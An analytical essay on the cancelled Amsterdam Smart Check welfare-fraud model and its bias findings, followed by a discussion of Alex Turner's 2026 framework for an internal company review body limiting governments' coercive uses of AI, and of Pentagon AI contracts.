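The new bias was harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a difference of 22 per cent would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would appear about 15 per cent of the time. This fits the city's description of its bias analysis as inconclusive, although the bias by nationality had also reversed, which gave the city another reason to worry.

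### Why the alderman could stop it

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the executive and the council to end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month, Groot Wassink told the council he had decided to stop the project. He later explained that a pilot with "enormous bias" would have been very hard for him to justify, and that other parties would have rightly criticised him. In Bovens's terms, the prospect of being questioned by a forum was enough to affect his decision.

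Several features of the project made this decision easier than it was in the Robodebt case. The city had called the project a test, and de Koning said it wanted to see whether the model worked, not to insist that it must. The city had also decided beforehand to judge the model on bias and on whether it outperformed caseworkers, so the developers could not switch to easier criteria after a bad result. Because the city published its plans and gave reporters the model, such a result would have been hard to hide. One politician was responsible for the decision, so nobody could pass the problem to another department.

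The relatively small sums involved probably also made the system easier to stop. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and the expected savings were small compared with the $1 billion that Australian officials had linked to averaging.

The standard for stopping was less satisfactory. Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, objects that nobody can, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. Setting a maximum gap between groups, and a minimum number of applications on which to measure it, would have given the developers a test they could pass. It would also have bound an alderman who wanted to continue despite a bad result.

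### Did the process work, or did it start too late?

The process can be defended because the city found the fault before the model had scored 1,600 applications. An agency that skipped the pilot would have relied on the earlier tests, in which reweighting seemed to have solved the problem. The objectors could not have supplied this evidence, because they had no way to know that the bias would change direction.

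Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the result. She said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" her group had opposed the pilot. De Zwart thinks the city used every recommended tool, including bias tests and a human rights assessment, on an idea that was bad from the start. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

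The objectors have the stronger argument about timing. A pilot can measure errors, but whether a city should profile every welfare applicant to find a small number of frauds is a political question. The city council could have debated it in 2022, when the Participation Council raised it. If councillors had then approved a pilot, the developers would have had a mandate and perhaps an agreed limit on bias. If they had refused, the city would have saved over a year of work and spared applicants a live test.

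A rule that the executive must answer affected people's objections in public, before elected councillors vote, would have given the Participation Council more influence without letting it decide alone. A veto over every system would be harder to justify, because welfare recipients have an interest in avoiding even justified checks, and other residents pay for the benefits. The city has since given affected people less influence, at least formally, because the Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

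### Back to the caseworkers

Caseworkers again choose which applications to investigate, although the city's analysis found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision" because the old process has biases too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a single model applies the same fault to every application, while caseworkers may differ. That difference does not justify leaving a known bias among caseworkers uncorrected.

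Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the council from 2024, describes the safeguards the city has without the model. A second person checks every decision on an application, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about religion or origin. The second check applies to the decision about the benefit and would not necessarily reveal that caseworkers had investigated too many women, because each file could look reasonable by itself.

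Complaints are unlikely to reveal human bias either, because an applicant knows that the city investigated her but not how often it investigates men with similar applications. Between 2021 and 2023, the department received 301 complaints about how staff treated people. Since 2020, it had registered only four complaints with the word "discrimination" in the description. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

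## A 2026 proposal for review inside the companies that supply governments

Amsterdam's own developers built Smart Check, so only the city could stop it. When an agency buys a system, the supplier also has some power, because it can refuse the sale, set conditions or switch the system off. In 2026, Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, proposed a way for suppliers to use that power. His framework, published on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, sets two limits on what governments may do with a company's AI. A review body made up of the company's staff would check contracts against those limits.

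### How Google responded

Turner describes the framework's origins in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). After federal agents shot two people dead in January, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration enforcement. In February, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, a rival AI company, allow "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. President Trump then announced that the Pentagon would stop working with Anthropic, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026).

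Turner expected Google to face the same demand, so he wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules that it could offer instead. On March 17, he proposed that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1, Turner contacted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. One of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who told him he would not hear back for months.

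On April 27, the press reported that Google had signed a contract with the Pentagon. The contract let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for any lawful government purpose (OECD, *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal*, 2026). Turner wrote in his essay that the policy staff never evaluated his proposal. In October, he testified under subpoena to the New York City Council that the staff were still reviewing it when Google signed (Stan, *More likely than not that humanity loses control*, 2026). Both accounts are Turner's own, and in both, Google signed before anyone had finished assessing the proposal.

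### Which agencies and uses it covers

The framework applies to any government body that uses coercive authority over people, such as surveillance, investigation, detention or force. That includes ICE, city police departments and foreign intelligence agencies. The version Turner showed Google covered only fourteen Western countries that share intelligence.

The first standard bars a government from using the company's AI in a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each attack. It also covers non-lethal force and force used by police, but exempts automated defences against incoming missiles.

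The second standard bans profiling people who are not already identified subjects of an investigation. A government may not use the AI to search bulk data and produce risk scores or threat assessments for them, or use the AI's output to make someone a subject. A human must first find facts about that person from another source, much as Detroit's detectives now need evidence besides a face match.

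This standard would probably rule out using Mobile Fortify on strangers in the street. The framework also bars an agency from sharing the AI with another agency without telling the supplier, and it requires a new review if the other agency is coercive. Under such a contract, NEC would have had to review ICE's use of the matching technology it had supplied to CBP.

The standards have some large gaps. They exempt openly acknowledged data analysis for purposes other than intelligence, so they would probably allow Robodebt, Smart Check and the housing benefit agency's fraud score. They also exclude ordinary computing and storage. Google says immigration agents use only its commercially available cloud services, so the framework might not affect some of the sales that prompted Turner's campaign.

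The rules for people in the United States are also unclear. One clause requires a federal judge to approve AI analysis of an individual, while another exempts named people covered by a legal authorisation under local law. A warrant from a Michigan magistrate would fail the first clause but satisfy the second. The review body would have to decide which clause applied to Detroit's police.

### What counts as human control

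Turner's test of human control asks more than whether someone approved the decision:

- **A decision-maker.** An identifiable person must form an independent judgement about each use of force and be legally accountable for it.
- **An official responsible for the pattern.** A designated commander or official answers for how the agency uses the system overall, including violations they should have known about.
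- **Workable conditions.** The review body considers the number of recommendations per reviewer, the time for each decision relative to its complexity, the quality of the information, the design of the screen and the pace of operations.

A system fails the test if it produces recommendations faster than people can evaluate them, even if a human approves each one. Turner wrote the test for the use of force, but it also fits other coercive actions. In the housing benefit example, the reviewer's workload would probably have failed the third part of the test. The second part would have made a senior official answer for that workload, so the agency could not have blamed only the reviewer.

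The framework sets no maximum caseload or minimum review time because the right figures depend on the task. That is reasonable, but it lets a review body under commercial pressure accept almost any workload. The listed factors describe working conditions, not results. Reviewers with plenty of time can still miss errors, and unlike Green's proposal, the framework does not require an agency to test them on cases with known mistakes.

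If an agency insists on "all lawful use", the framework requires it to show the company the legal analysis behind its plans. A neutral auditor accepted by both sides then checks whether the agency complies. The framework does not cover what happens if the two sides cannot agree on an auditor, though the company could decline the contract.

### A review body without a veto

The chief scientist appoints all seven members of the review body. At least four come from AI research or development, and two come from the teams that serve government customers. Those two may not review their own teams' contracts. The seventh member comes from outside AI research and engineering, for example a lawyer who specialises in the law of war.

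Contracts that might breach either standard go through these steps:

1. The body has ten working days to review the contract before the company signs, and can take ten more. If it raises no objection in time, the company may sign.
2. The body classifies the contract as compliant, requiring modification or non-compliant.
3. The chief scientist receives any finding of non-compliance and can pass it to the chief executive. Either of them can proceed anyway but must explain why in writing.
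4. If six of the seven members still disagree, or five when the finding concerns force, they send it to a committee of the company's board. The committee does not have to act.
5. A yearly report tells all staff who work on the relevant AI how many findings leaders overrode, who overrode them and whether the body still disagreed.

The body reviews most other contracts after the company has signed them. It can veto only changes to the monitoring that lets the company detect misuse. For uses that might breach either standard, the company must run the AI where the company can monitor it and suspend it within 72 hours. Military networks with no connection to the company can have only narrow models, for tasks such as translation.

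Turner gave the body no veto over contracts because he wanted a proposal that executives might accept. He included the right to go to the board as something to bargain away. He put more effort into making the body hard to abolish. In 2025, Google had removed from its principles its ban on AI for weapons and certain surveillance. Under the framework, leaders must give staff 30 days' written notice before changing or dissolving the body, and disclose any unresolved findings of non-compliance. Cutting the body's budget or leaving seats empty counts as a change.

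The body still depends heavily on the chief scientist. Dean left Google in August 2026 to found a company. Turner had planned for such a departure by having the body's chair take over the chief scientist's powers under the framework, but the chief scientist also chooses the chair. A chief scientist who favours military sales could fill all seven seats with people who share that view.

### What staff learn from the count

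Suppose the body reviews 40 contracts and finds five non-compliant, and leaders override four of those findings. Staff would learn these figures but not the reasons for the overrides. An override that lets police profile a whole city would count the same as one over a minor breach. A year with no overrides would be just as hard to interpret, because leaders may have followed every finding or the body's members may have stopped objecting.

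The count does matter in one practical way, because leaders who override many findings might struggle to staff their projects. Employees can ask whether the contract they work on is compliant. If they learn that leaders overrode a finding against it, the company cannot require them to keep working on it.

Otherwise, the framework relies on leaders caring what their employees think, and Google had just signed the deal despite employee opposition. About 250 employees had signed a petition that Turner organised, and more than 600 had signed a later letter against classified contracts. However, earlier protests and a legal brief signed by Google staff had made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on the company. A yearly number puts less pressure on leaders than a petition, although it is harder for them to dispute.

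In an interview reproduced in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis doubted that any such structure works and predicted that even if a company had such a board, it would fail under real pressure. He preferred to earn trust and take part in decisions. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure, but without transparency and with shares in the company to protect. His reply is a good argument for keeping a record, but it does not show that a record would change leaders' decisions.

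In Bovens's terms, the staff are at best a weak forum. They can resign or refuse an assignment, but they have no right to question the chief executive about an override. People whom the police profile or detain have even less power, because they never see the report. The report already leaves out classified and confidential details, so the company could publish it or send it to Congress without revealing them.

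### Confidential findings

A company lawyer attends every meeting of the review body. Turner wants this to bring the body's discussions and findings under attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. Members could then write frankly that a contract would let police profile protesters, without worrying that an opponent in court would read it.

Suppose police wrongly detain a man after such profiling and he sues the supplier. His best evidence that the company knew the risk could be a finding that the contract was non-compliant, together with the chief executive's reasons for overriding that finding. The company could withhold both. Turner also expects that it could release favourable records to show it was careful. That may be optimistic, since US courts do not protect everything said in front of a lawyer, and a company that discloses part of a privileged record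 may have to disclose related parts.

Secrecy matters more when the victim cannot sue the government. Turner cites a 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a military contractor, over torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The government was immune. No court has held an AI supplier liable in a similar way, but if one did, the supplier might be the only party from which victims could collect damages. The framework would give the supplier a reason to investigate the risks but would keep the results from the victims, who have the strongest claim to them.

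### Should companies police elected governments?

Critics object that a supplier's executives, unlike a government, are not elected. *Aligning Anthropic* argues that a defence department needs clear rules about what it may do and cannot leave operational control to someone else. It gives the example of a missile heading for the United States while officials wait to learn whether they may use the company's AI against it.

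Turner exempts missile defence and leaves operational procedures to the military. He also proposes retiring each standard once Congress passes binding, independently enforced rules that are at least as strict. In reply to a reader, he wrote that declining to provide a product to the military should not count as "antagonistic" to the government.

That answer works for refusing a sale, which any company can normally do, but it is less convincing for switching off a system that soldiers or police already rely on. The chief scientist and the chief executive would decide whether to suspend a system, and could restrict it partially if a full suspension would endanger personnel. The company would also judge whether a law from Congress was strict enough to replace its own standards.

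Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that companies are poorly placed to police government use, since contracts often forbid them to keep any data. The framework would require monitoring and make companies turn down contracts whose secrecy prevented it. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms and that xAI, another AI company, would still have supplied it. He argues that Google could then have walked away and perhaps formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. Thompson's reply to officials who say that someone else would have done it also applies to suppliers, since that defense would excuse every company willing to sell.

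However, a company that refuses can lose government business. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars a company from federal contracts. Wiblin, a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of AI development, objected that the label could let the government dictate how private companies operate.

Commenters on Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* disagreed about whether his campaign counted as governance. One called it a petition and saw it as a reason to invest in enforced laws. Another replied that the proposed policies would have enforced DeepMind's existing commitments, and that the law has no general way to punish a company for changing its mind. The first commenter has the better argument, because leaders could choose whether to adopt the framework and could abolish it with 30 days' notice. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental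 AI Deployments*, the legal research group LawAI suggests that Congress approve the most important government AI systems, which would be a more democratic check.

A third reader suggested that companies could sign such contracts and then secretly fail to comply. Turner answered that Google could not do this, because its contract gives it no veto and requires it to adapt its safety systems to the military's needs. Secret non-compliance would also leave no record of who decided what.

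### What other suppliers accepted

The contract terms that became public in the spring of 2026 were much looser than Turner's. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* quotes OpenAI's agreement, which allows "all lawful purposes" and ties its limit on autonomous weapons to existing legal rules. *All Lawful Use* objects that the department can change its policies at any time. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the policies as they stood at signing, but the article doubts this.

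OpenAI kept some practical control. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal account from inside the company, says the contract lets OpenAI use its own safety software and have its own engineers in place. The account accepts that the models may eventually help humans select targets, and calls for extensive testing first.

Google said it agreed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Turner called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Pentagon official later named eight suppliers, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as supporting the military "for all lawful use cases". If one refused a particular use, the Pentagon could turn to the others.

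Stricter terms would also need a means of enforcement. Lawfare, a legal website, notes that many of these deals may be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal procurement rules, so the safeguards are whatever the two sides negotiate. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer quoted in a comment on *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, says that under ordinary government contracts a supplier usually cannot simply terminate when the government breaks the terms. A company that adopted Turner's framework would therefore have to write its rights to monitor, suspend and terminate into each contract.

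State governments rarely negotiate terms of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) analysed thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 per cent of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 2.4 per cent dealt with fairness and accountability, and some contracts last a decade or more.
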